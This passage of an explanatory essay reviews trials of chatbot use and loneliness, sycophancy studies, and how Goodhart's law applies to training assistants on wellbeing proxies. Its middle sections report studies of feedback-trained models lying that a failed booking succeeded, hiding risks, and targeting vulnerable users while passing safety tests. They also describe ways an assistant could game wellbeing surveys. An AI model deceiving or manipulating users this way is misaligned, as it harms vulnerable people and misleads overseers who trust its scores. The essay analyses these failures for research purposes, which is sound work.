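*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

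On average, participants were very slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

In the best-known result, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after adjustment for how they had been at the start. If time spent is a sign of liking, then what people liked conflicted with how they fared. But the researchers did not assign the extra time, so it may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a person whose relationship ended in the second week might use the chatbot more because she had become lonelier, and adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not account for this.

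When people were randomly assigned to voice or text, the design they used most also seemed to be better for them. People talked longest with the expressive voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time.

This result is hard to trust, however, because it compares people who spent equal time, and the chatbot's design itself affected how long people talked. Six minutes a day is typical use of the expressive voice but heavy use of text. If heavy users tend to be lonelier for other reasons, the voice will look beneficial even if it does nothing. The difference in usage is large enough for this to matter. Loneliness rose by 0.03 points with usage, on a four-point scale. If that is the figure for each extra minute, the 1.8 extra minutes with the expressive voice correspond to about 0.05 points, more than the 0.03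 points by which the voice seemed to reduce loneliness. An online bibliography's summary of the trial by Fang and colleagues reports no main effects of the assigned conditions, so the apparent benefit of voice is weak evidence that usage and wellbeing agree.

### Sycophancy and the people in users' lives

The clearest conflicts come from studies of sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. In experiments published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots tended to go along with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). Anderson and colleagues report in their summary of the results that talking to a sycophantic model also made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. Participants still rated the sycophantic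 answers more highly.

These experiments measured people's intentions just after a conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone. The finding may also depend on which outcome is measured. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 1,099 people, in which one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less.

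The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. Three groups discussed personal matters in 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group used no AI. The sycophantic version was told to support users' views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side.

People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. This means a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic version would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were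 no difference between the groups.

The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them, so it isn't clear that the sycophantic group's relationships had become worse. But users of the neutral version felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while the gap for users of the sycophantic version was only 0.13 points. In the researchers' analysis, the smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. People may find a friend less satisfying once an AI listens to them without interrupting, even if the friend listens as well as before. A hedonist would count the lost satisfaction as a harm in itself, while others would want to know whether the friendship suffered.

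The trial is limited evidence about ordinary use. Satisfaction with other people was one of several exploratory outcomes, and the three AI groups did not differ in how good people felt in general. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone, because sycophancy was most likely to matter there. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it provides no comparison for the measures that the other groups completed weekly. The trial shows that the sycophantic version was worse than the neutral one for satisfaction with other people, but it does not show that people would have been better off using neither.

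In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled and in random order, and choose which to continue with. This choice resembles the comparisons used in RLHF. The sycophantic style received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that it gave the most useful advice.

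In the three-week trial, though, users rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful, so asking about helpfulness isn't a reliable safeguard. Helpfulness ratings matched later wellbeing when the chatbot was warm, but not later satisfaction when it was sycophantic. People may find it easier to tell friendliness from help than to tell agreement from help.

### When chatbots reduce loneliness

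Other research supports a more favourable view. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely. It helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a week-long study, the companion reduced loneliness repeatedly, and the researchers attributed much of the benefit to users feeling heard. In these studies, people's experience at the time matched how they felt over the following days.

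A longer trial with a different comparison gave a less favourable result. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot was no more effective than the diary. Metko, summarising the study in the newsletter BrainPost, describes AI as a good way to improve mood immediately, but people as better at reducing loneliness over time.

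The two sets of results differ in at least three ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Duration.** De Freitas and colleagues followed people for a week at most, and Li and colleagues for two. As with felt competence, daily use can make relief that fades within a day or so look lasting.
- **Comparison.** A chatbot can easily be better than watching videos and still be no better than a diary. The human comparison also changed. A stranger in a single conversation offers little that a chatbot can't, but a fellow student who texts every day for two weeks may become a friend.
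- **Outcome.** How lonely someone feels after a conversation is partly a matter of mood. How lonely she has been in general depends more on whom she sees, and a good conversation with a chatbot doesn't change that.

Both findings could be true, because a chatbot might make a student less lonely for an evening without making her less lonely over the semester. That relief would still help someone who needs it at the time, but a developer should not treat the favourable result as evidence of a lasting benefit.

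Two larger studies suggest that chatbot companionship may even increase loneliness. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week experiment by the research network CESifo with more than 12,000 French adults, in which talking to a chatbot may have left people lonelier although they felt better about the conversation. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months, the longest follow-up among these studies. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time. But people in this study chose whether to use a chatbot, and some may have turned to one because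 they expected a lonely period, for example before a move to a new city.

The effect may also vary between people. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. The average effect across all users could then be close to zero even if some people benefited and others became more isolated.

### The results compared

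The table shows whether the assistant or conversation that did better at the time also did better later.

| Comparison | At the time | Later outcome | Delay | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice or hobby chat (Luettgau and colleagues) | Lower wellbeing after advice (−0.09) | No difference in wellbeing | 2–3 weeks | Neither: the early difference disappeared |
| Warm or cold chatbot (Kirk and colleagues) | Warm more engaging (+11 points out of 100) | No difference in emotional or social health; more attachment to the AI | 4 weeks | No later benefit to match the ratings |
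| Emotional or political topics (Kirk and colleagues) | Emotional more likeable (+3.9 points) | Slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 SD) | 4 weeks | Conflict |
| Expressive voice or text (Fang and colleagues) | More minutes with voice | Slightly less loneliness at equal use | 4 weeks | Possible agreement, but doubtful |
| More or less use (Fang and colleagues) | More minutes by choice | More loneliness and dependence | 4 weeks | Conflict, but not randomised |
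| Sycophantic or less sycophantic answers (Cheng and colleagues) | Sycophantic answers rated higher | Less considerate intentions | Same session | Conflict, with no later measurement |
| Sycophantic or neutral chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Sycophantic more helpful and understanding | Less satisfaction with other people (−0.20 SD) | 3 weeks | Conflict |
| AI companion or other activities (De Freitas and colleagues) | Less loneliness after a conversation | Repeated reductions in loneliness | Up to a week | Agreement |
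| Chatbot or diary (Li and colleagues) | Better mood | No difference in loneliness | 2 weeks | No later benefit to match the mood |
| Chatbot use in France (Osmonbekov) | Better feelings about the conversation | Possibly more loneliness | 4 weeks | Possible conflict |

Short-term and later outcomes conflict more often than they agree in the table, but conflicts are probably overrepresented because researchers mostly studied flattery and companionship, where they had reason to expect them. A trial of assistants that edit letters or explain tax forms might find that the version people prefer is also the one that helps them most. Several comparisons found no later difference, so high ratings in those cases don't indicate either benefit or harm.

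Even so, these results are a problem for training on approval alone. Long-run wellbeing is most at stake when AI gives relationship advice or keeps lonely people company, and no trial in the table lasting longer than a week clearly shows that the version people liked more left them better off.

### What a month can and cannot show

Trials like these can test whether approval tracks outcomes over weeks. The current ones are too few and too different to give a general answer. One measures how engaging a chatbot is and another how many minutes people use it, and the later outcomes range from emotional health to satisfaction with friends. A developer could answer much of the question within a couple of months by assigning users to many versions of an assistant and checking whether the versions with higher ratings also produced better outcomes at four weeks.

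Any answer from these trials would apply most directly to people who behave like the participants. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that those willing to take part are unrepresentative. Researchers also paid many of the participants to talk at set times about set topics, so the trials provide little evidence about people who turn to an assistant at two in the morning because they can't sleep.

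A trial that lasts weeks cannot show whether its results predict outcomes decades later. Some effects may take longer than a month to appear. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made work more productive at first, but the specialists' expertise gradually eroded. Longer trials would be difficult to run because the control group would not stay away from AI. A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before the trial.

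Suppose an assistant lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.01 SD in the first month. None of these trials was large enough to detect a loss that small. If the loss grows by the same amount every month, it will reach 0.6 SD after five years, which is a large change in someone's life. If people adapt, the loss will stay at 0.01 SD or disappear. A four-week trial would give the same results in both cases.

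## What happens when a proxy becomes the target

Nobody had trained the assistants in those trials to raise the outcomes the researchers later measured. If a developer trained an assistant on one of these outcomes, such as satisfaction with other people after three weeks, training would favour whatever raised people's answers, some of which might not improve their lives. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. How quickly and how badly a measure fails depends on the cause of the failure.

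### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, which often occur together. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score, including luck. If a developer tests 100 versions of an assistant and releases the one whose users report the best relationships, that version is probably better than average, but its users probably also happened to include more couples having a good month.

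Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the problem for AI systems in general, calls it the easiest form to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. These views are compatible. Discounting corrects the developer's forecast of how good the chosen version will be, but if all 100 scores are equally noisy, it shrinks them in the same proportion, so the same version still comes first. Discounting can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, for example because the developer tested those versions on fewer people.

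Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose that h hours of flow a week change a person's wellbeing by

0.04h − 0.001h² SD.

Among people with up to 10 hours, this looks almost like a straight line, rising by 0.3 SD. At 40 hours the formula gives zero, perhaps because so much absorption leaves little time for sleep or friends, but a developer who extended the line would expect a gain of 1.2 SD. Here the same curve applied throughout, but the data covered too little of it. In other cases the process itself changes. Fewer quarrels usually mean a better relationship, but if a couple never quarrel, one of them may have given up objecting.

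Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the causal connections that made a measure informative. For example, a woman's wellbeing affects her mood on the day of a survey, and her mood affects her answers. If an assistant cheers her up just before she answers, her answers will reflect that more than her wellbeing. In a milder version, the measure and wellbeing share a cause. Free time may make people both less lonely and happier, so an assistant that frees up everyone's evenings could do real good. But once everyone has free evenings, the remaining differences in loneliness may be a weaker guide to wellbeing, and further efforts to reduce loneliness may improve wellbeing less than the developer expects.

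In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits a proxy for goals that differ from those of the people who chose it. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly apocryphal story of British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Similarly, a company might pay its product teams more when their users report being less lonely, and one team might find that scores improve if the survey appears right after a pleasant chat. An AI system that pursued high scores by any available means could do the same without anyone at the company intending it.

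### What the best of 100 gains

It is possible to calculate the cost of regressional Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a proxy that equals the target X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, a proxy score of p implies an expected target of

p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

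If a proxy is the target plus independent noise, the fraction of a high proxy score that reflects the target is, on average, the square of the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.3, that fraction is 0.09, and the other 91% of the score is noise. Because the noise also spreads the proxy's scores more widely than the target's, the expected gain on the target is the correlation itself times the gain on the proxy when each is measured in its own standard deviations.

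The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 SD above average. Picking the best of 100 versions on the proxy therefore gains

0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 SD

on the target. This is still much better than choosing at random, though there is about a 22% chance that the chosen version is worse than average for users, and around 29 of the 99 rejected versions would have been better.

These standard deviations measure variation between versions of the assistant, which is probably much smaller than the variation between people. If versions typically change their users' wellbeing by 0.02 of the standard deviation between people, the gain is only 0.015 of that standard deviation. The correlation of 0.3 is also a guess, because nobody knows how closely different versions' effects on a proxy match their effects on wellbeing.

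The calculation also assumes that the correlation holds under selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, stronger selection brings diminishing gains. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the true goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

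Suppose, for example, that one version in 100 games the survey. It always scores 5 SD above average on the proxy but lowers users' wellbeing by 1 SD. The other 99% behave as before. The table gives the expected effect on wellbeing when a developer picks the highest scorer.

| Versions compared | No version games the survey | One in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.46 SD | +0.32 SD |
| 100 | +0.75 SD | −0.36 SD |
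| 1,000 | +0.97 SD | −1.00 SD |

A developer who compares ten versions of a model will probably never see one that scores well on the survey without helping users, but a developer who compares 1,000 will almost certainly pick one. That version will have a much better score, but users would have been better off with one chosen at random.

### How to raise a score without improving a life

An assistant could game a wellbeing survey without intending to deceive. Training makes behaviour more common if it has led to higher scores, regardless of why the scores were higher.

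Suppose a man complains that his girlfriend never asks about his day, and the assistant replies that most couples drift this way and that he may be expecting too much. He feels less aggrieved, and the next month he rates the quality of his relationship 16 out of 21 instead of 13, although nothing has changed at home. A developer can't simply forbid this advice, because some people do expect too much. A good friend might say so to a man who is angry that his girlfriend can't guess what he is thinking.

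An assistant could also raise the average score by influencing who answers the survey. Suppose 800 users would rate their lives 8 out of 10 and 200 would rate theirs 4, for an average of 7.2. If half of the unhappy users stop answering, the average rises to 7.56, although nobody's life has improved. That increase is about 0.22 SD, or twice the effect of the better of the two large couple programmes. The assistant might cause it just by being slightly less patient with miserable users, so that more of them leave before the question appears.

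If flow were the target, the assistant could supply tasks that are absorbing but worthless. An endless series of word puzzles, each adjusted to the user's skill, would meet all three conditions for flow, and the user would truthfully report several more hours of it a week. Apart from losing less money, he would be no better off than gamblers in the absorbed state that researchers call dark flow.

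The hardest case to detect is a change in what people mean by "satisfied". An assistant that taught its users to call any week without a disaster satisfying would raise their satisfaction scores without making their lives better. Researchers can look for this by asking users to rate short descriptions of imaginary lives as well as their own. If users of one version of the assistant start giving the same descriptions higher ratings, their standards have probably shifted. Such a shift is still hard to interpret, since a person who has learned to be grateful for ordinary weeks may also enjoy them more.

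Most of these users would answer honestly, so checks for careless or false answers wouldn't help. Some would also be pleased with what the assistant did. Lehman and Ngo warn in The Gradient that optimising a measure of wellbeing that leaves out autonomy might produce paternalistic systems, which make people happy by taking decisions away from them. Adding a question about autonomy would help, unless the assistant also convinced users that they had made the decisions themselves.

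### Overoptimisation in the laboratory

Gao and colleagues measured how a model's real performance changes as it is trained to raise a flawed score. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the measure of real performance. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between answers. Then they optimised a language model to score well with a smaller reward model and used the gold model to score the results.

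The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score that they were optimising kept rising. In one method, the language model wrote n answers to each prompt and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from the original ones, α sets the size of the early gains and β how quickly they disappear. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so the best stopping point is halfway to the point where the entire gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

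Regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long.

Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. This is discouraging for training on long-run outcomes, because each comparison between two people's trajectories takes months to collect. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the original model.

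These were GPT-3 models, which are far weaker than today's. Gao and colleagues didn't expect such models to manipulate a score deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The experiment also favored the proxy, because the smaller reward models learned from labels that were correct by definition. A wellbeing survey is an imperfect measure even before anyone trains a reward model on it. Gao and colleagues say the gap between the labels and what people really want is the main thing their experiment leaves out.

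### Models that learned whom to mislead

Later research used a signal closer to the one assistants receive from their users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the situations they tested.

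Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to behave badly wherever that earned better ratings. In one situation, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which improved their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks. These results suggest that a short delay before collecting ratings may not be enough, because these ratings came after the user had acted but before any of the long-term damage.

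Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of simulated users in therapy-like conversations. Most users now rated sound advice highly, and as few as 2% rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as drug use. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by what users had revealed about themselves. It encouraged the habits of the vulnerable minority and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

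Averages would almost certainly hide this. If 2% of users each lose 1 SD of wellbeing, the average falls by only 0.02 SD. A developer would need about 39,000 people per version to detect that drop reliably. If the harmed users also give better ratings than before, the developer's main score will rise. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

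The usual remedies only partly worked. The researchers added safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of it in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

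Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and this reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, an assistant's stated concern for wellbeing is poor evidence that its training has made it good for people.

The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers built situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, so a critic could fairly say that the setup produced the result. But their claim requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which is easy to believe. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can't adapt to their individual weaknesses, but it may know a great deal about its users. Wellbeing scores have to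 come from users, so in this respect they are easier to game than the ratings in ordinary RLHF.

### The GPT-4o update

A public example came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

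OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The company also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

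Adding a useful measure therefore seems to have made the overall reward worse. A reward is a weighted sum, so giving one part more weight reduces the relative weight of the others. The ratings apparently favoured agreement, which the other signals had helped to restrain. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. He thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

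*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before release didn't catch the problem, though some testers felt the model was slightly "off". Users responded well in A/B tests, which randomly assign people to the old or new version, and this persuaded the company to go ahead. But the A/B tests measured immediate reactions, much like the user ratings that had shaped the model, so they couldn't reveal the weakness in that training signal.

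Nobody seems to have measured how the GPT-4o update affected people's wellbeing, and few would expect a few days' use to have a lasting average effect. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people became less satisfied with others after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, is better evidence of harm. The GPT-4o case is more useful as evidence that a leading developer could run its usual tests and still release a model that had plainly learned to please. The problem came to light because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice and complain. An assistant that persuaded people to expect a little less of their partners would probably attract few complaints.

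### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook came closer to optimising for a wellbeing proxy. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over videos and articles that people watch or read passively. He cited research suggesting that social media can be good for people when they use it to connect with those they care about. He also said he expected people to spend less time on the site, so the company was prepared to give up some engagement.

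Software can't measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook's ranking relied on things it could count, including comments, reactions and shares. A long exchange between old friends and a fight about immigration both produce many comments. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts did well under the new system. Some European parties had told the company that they now published more negative messages as a result. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions.

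Two forms of Goodhart's law seem to have combined here. Closeness and anger both lead people to comment, so posts that drew more comments didn't necessarily bring people closer. Publishers with their own goals also learned to provoke anger. The documents mostly concerned what people posted and shared, so they are indirect evidence about wellbeing. They also don't show that users would have been better off under the old ranking, which had features of its own that favoured sensational posts.

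A relationship questionnaire is a better proxy than a count of comments, because people at least report how their relationships are going. Fewer outside parties also compete for a place in an assistant's answers. But publishers took months to discover what the new ranking rewarded, while reinforcement learning searches for rewarded behaviour automatically.

### Defences and their limits

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) reviews ways to make measures harder to game in fields such as education, business and medicine. Most of these methods have a counterpart in AI training, though the review doesn't test them there. The table lists five defences and the failures they address.

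| Defence | Failure it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures | Noise in one score, and neglect of whatever it omits | Measures with the same weakness fail together |
| Reports from partners or friends | Changes in how users answer | Others see less, and the assistant can reach them through the user |
| Caps on optimisation | Breakdown of the link at extreme scores | Nobody knows in advance where to stop |
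| Measures withheld from training | Gains that exist only in the training score | The measure wears out as developers use it |
| Repeated validation against later outcomes | A link that weakens as the assistant changes | Results take years |

Averaging several proxies reduces noise most when their errors are independent. Suppose a developer averages four proxies that each correlate at 0.3 with wellbeing. If their errors are independent, the average correlates at 0.53, and picking the highest-scoring of 100 versions raises wellbeing by 1.3 SD, compared with 0.75 SD using one proxy. Real wellbeing questionnaires overlap more than this. If the four proxies correlate at 0.5 with one another, their average correlates with wellbeing at only 0.38, and the gain is 0.95 SD.

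Additional measures also protect things that a single score would ignore. In Manheim's example, a school that counts only reading and arithmetic has a reason to cut art. But testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat in all of them. Relationship quality, life satisfaction and felt autonomy are all self-reported, so an assistant that makes people more agreeable when they answer surveys could raise all three scores.

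Partners and friends may notice changes that a user doesn't report. A man may say that he has never felt more connected, while a friend notices that he has stopped coming out on Fridays. Manheim suggests combining numbers with human judgment for similar reasons, though he notes that people can also win over human judges by flattering them or looking busy. The man's assistant could help him write excuses charming enough that his friend doesn't worry. If the assistant has persuaded both partners in a couple to expect less, their reports will agree but both will be misleading. As with measures of relationship quality, asking a partner may also put an abused user in danger.

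Caps limit how hard a developer pushes. In the earlier example, where one version in 100 games the survey, choosing the highest scorer of 1,000 lowers wellbeing by 1 SD. Suppose the developer instead picks at random from the top tenth. About one pick in ten will be a version that games the survey, and the others will be 0.54 SD better than average for users, so the expected effect is

0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.39 SD.

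This is even slightly better than taking the best of ten. It works because versions that game the survey are rare among the candidates, which is a reasonable assumption when nobody has yet optimised against the survey. The assumption is less safe in training, where gaming can become common because each round starts from the model that the last one produced.

Developers already use one cap during training, which is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the best trade-off between distance and quality, although they suspected that this depended on their settings. Stopping early helps only if the developer knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see when the gold score began to fall, but a developer who trains on a wellbeing proxy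 sees only the proxy, which keeps rising. In Williams and colleagues' study, models became harmful within a few rounds, so a cap loose enough to allow much improvement might also allow manipulation.

If a developer withholds a measure from training, the assistant has no direct incentive to raise it. If the proxy rises by 0.3 SD and a withheld measure of the same thing doesn't move, the gain is probably false. It helps if someone outside the company sends the questions, at a time the assistant can't predict, to a random sample of everyone who started using the assistant, including those who have stopped. Manheim warns that secret measures tend to lose their value with repeated use, and recommends changing them, as schools write new exams each year. This can happen even if the assistant never discovers the measure, because a developer who discards every version that does badly on it will keep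 some that do well by luck or by gaming it. Withholding a measure also achieves little if it misses the same problems as the training signal, as the A/B tests of GPT-4o showed.

Manheim also suggests trying to game a measure before adopting it. For a wellbeing survey, a developer could train one assistant to raise scores by any means and then study what it does. This would probably reveal the cruder tricks, such as driving away unhappy users. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that removing these tricks could leave subtler ones in their place.

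Repeated validation comes closest to dealing with the cause, because it checks whether the proxy still predicts later wellbeing among people who use the current assistant. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit in their own setting. If developers pause k times at equal distances during reinforcement learning and train a fresh reward model on new judgments, the final gold score rises by

βd × log k,

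provided that α and β stay the same from round to round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about 0.69βd. The fresh judgments counter the damage that causes the score to turn down, but not the ordinary loss to noise.

Raters can supply new preferences in days, so eight rounds are practical in ordinary RLHF. If a developer has to wait two years in each round to see how people's lives are going, eight rounds will take 16 years. The developer can shorten the wait by validating against outcomes after six months, but those outcomes are also a proxy, though a better one, and the developer has to trust that they still predict the later outcomes.

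## Training on the proxies or only testing with them

If training on a proxy makes it a less reliable measure of wellbeing, a developer could use it only to test finished models. Lehman and Ngo seem to support both approaches. In their essay in The Gradient, they call for research on integrating validated proxies into training, but they also write that "we do not want measures to be direct optimization targets".

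Much depends on what the essay means by "direct". It proposes using many different metrics, which it calls "metric federalism", and many different AI models, along with a process in which wellbeing evaluations inform how developers improve models. A developer might learn from a survey that users feel less able to make their own choices, collect examples of answers that leave decisions to the user, and train on those. The survey score would then never enter the reward. But a proxy built into RLHF is part of the reward, so it is still a target even if nine other measures are used alongside it. The essay doesn't explain how to avoid this.

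### Training in a mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues make the most direct case for training on the proxies. They argue that developers have to train on something, and that if they reject imperfect measures of wellbeing, they will keep using approval and engagement, whose effects on people's lives nobody audits. Anderson and colleagues would therefore train on wellbeing outcomes once researchers have validated them, in a mode that people opt into.

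In this mode, users would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what users ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. For the woman whose partner seems to be hiding money, a concierge could write her message immediately. A coach might first ask what else could explain the money and say why it was asking, perhaps because she had said she wanted the relationship to last. If she still wanted the message, the coach would write it.

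Some people would rather leave training alone and fix problems in the product, which is faster to change. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would continue to counteract such fixes, and that later product changes might weaken them. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

This position requires the measures to be validated first, but relationship quality, flow and the broader measures haven't been. For now, it therefore amounts to much the same thing as testing alone, with developers asking people follow-up questions but not training on the answers. Opting in also complicates the validation, because people who choose a coach probably differ from people who don't. A developer would have to randomise among the volunteers, for example by making half of them wait three months, and the result would apply only to the kind of person who volunteers.

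### What the flourishing benchmarks test

Lehman and Ngo distinguish a model's capabilities and behaviours from the ways people use it and its impacts on their lives. Relationship quality and flow measure impacts. The main flourishing benchmarks measure capabilities and behaviours, so they are further from long-run wellbeing.

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions in seven areas, including relationships, meaning, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions have a fixed correct answer, and many come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. Language models playing experts judge the answers to the rest. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a strong result in one area can't easily make up for a weak one in another. The best of 28 models, OpenAI's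 o3, scored 72 out of 100. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the web page for Gloo's *Flourishing AI* (2025) now links to a newer report from June 2026.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten leading models in 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. A language model judged whether the assistant had shown a particular behaviour in each conversation. For example, guiding a student towards her own solution counts as desirable, while doing the task for her without explanation counts as harmful. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. The majority of human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This agreement supports the judge's ratings, but it doesn't show that the behaviours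 improve anyone's life. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say researchers must eventually relate such behaviours to validated human outcomes.

Few of the people who build these tests want developers to use them only for testing. Hilliard and colleagues call for training methods that explicitly target flourishing. ImpactBench is meant to guide how developers design models. According to its website, it grew out of an October 2025 workshop. The summary in MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* lists "model optimization" in the workshop's roadmap.

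Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, are also less opposed to training than they first appear. They say their measure, Return on Flourishing, is not "a ready-made universal reward function". It is the change in flourishing that an AI system brings about, divided by the resources invested. But they also propose building flourishing into the objectives of AI systems, with the formula

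R = αΠ + βF,

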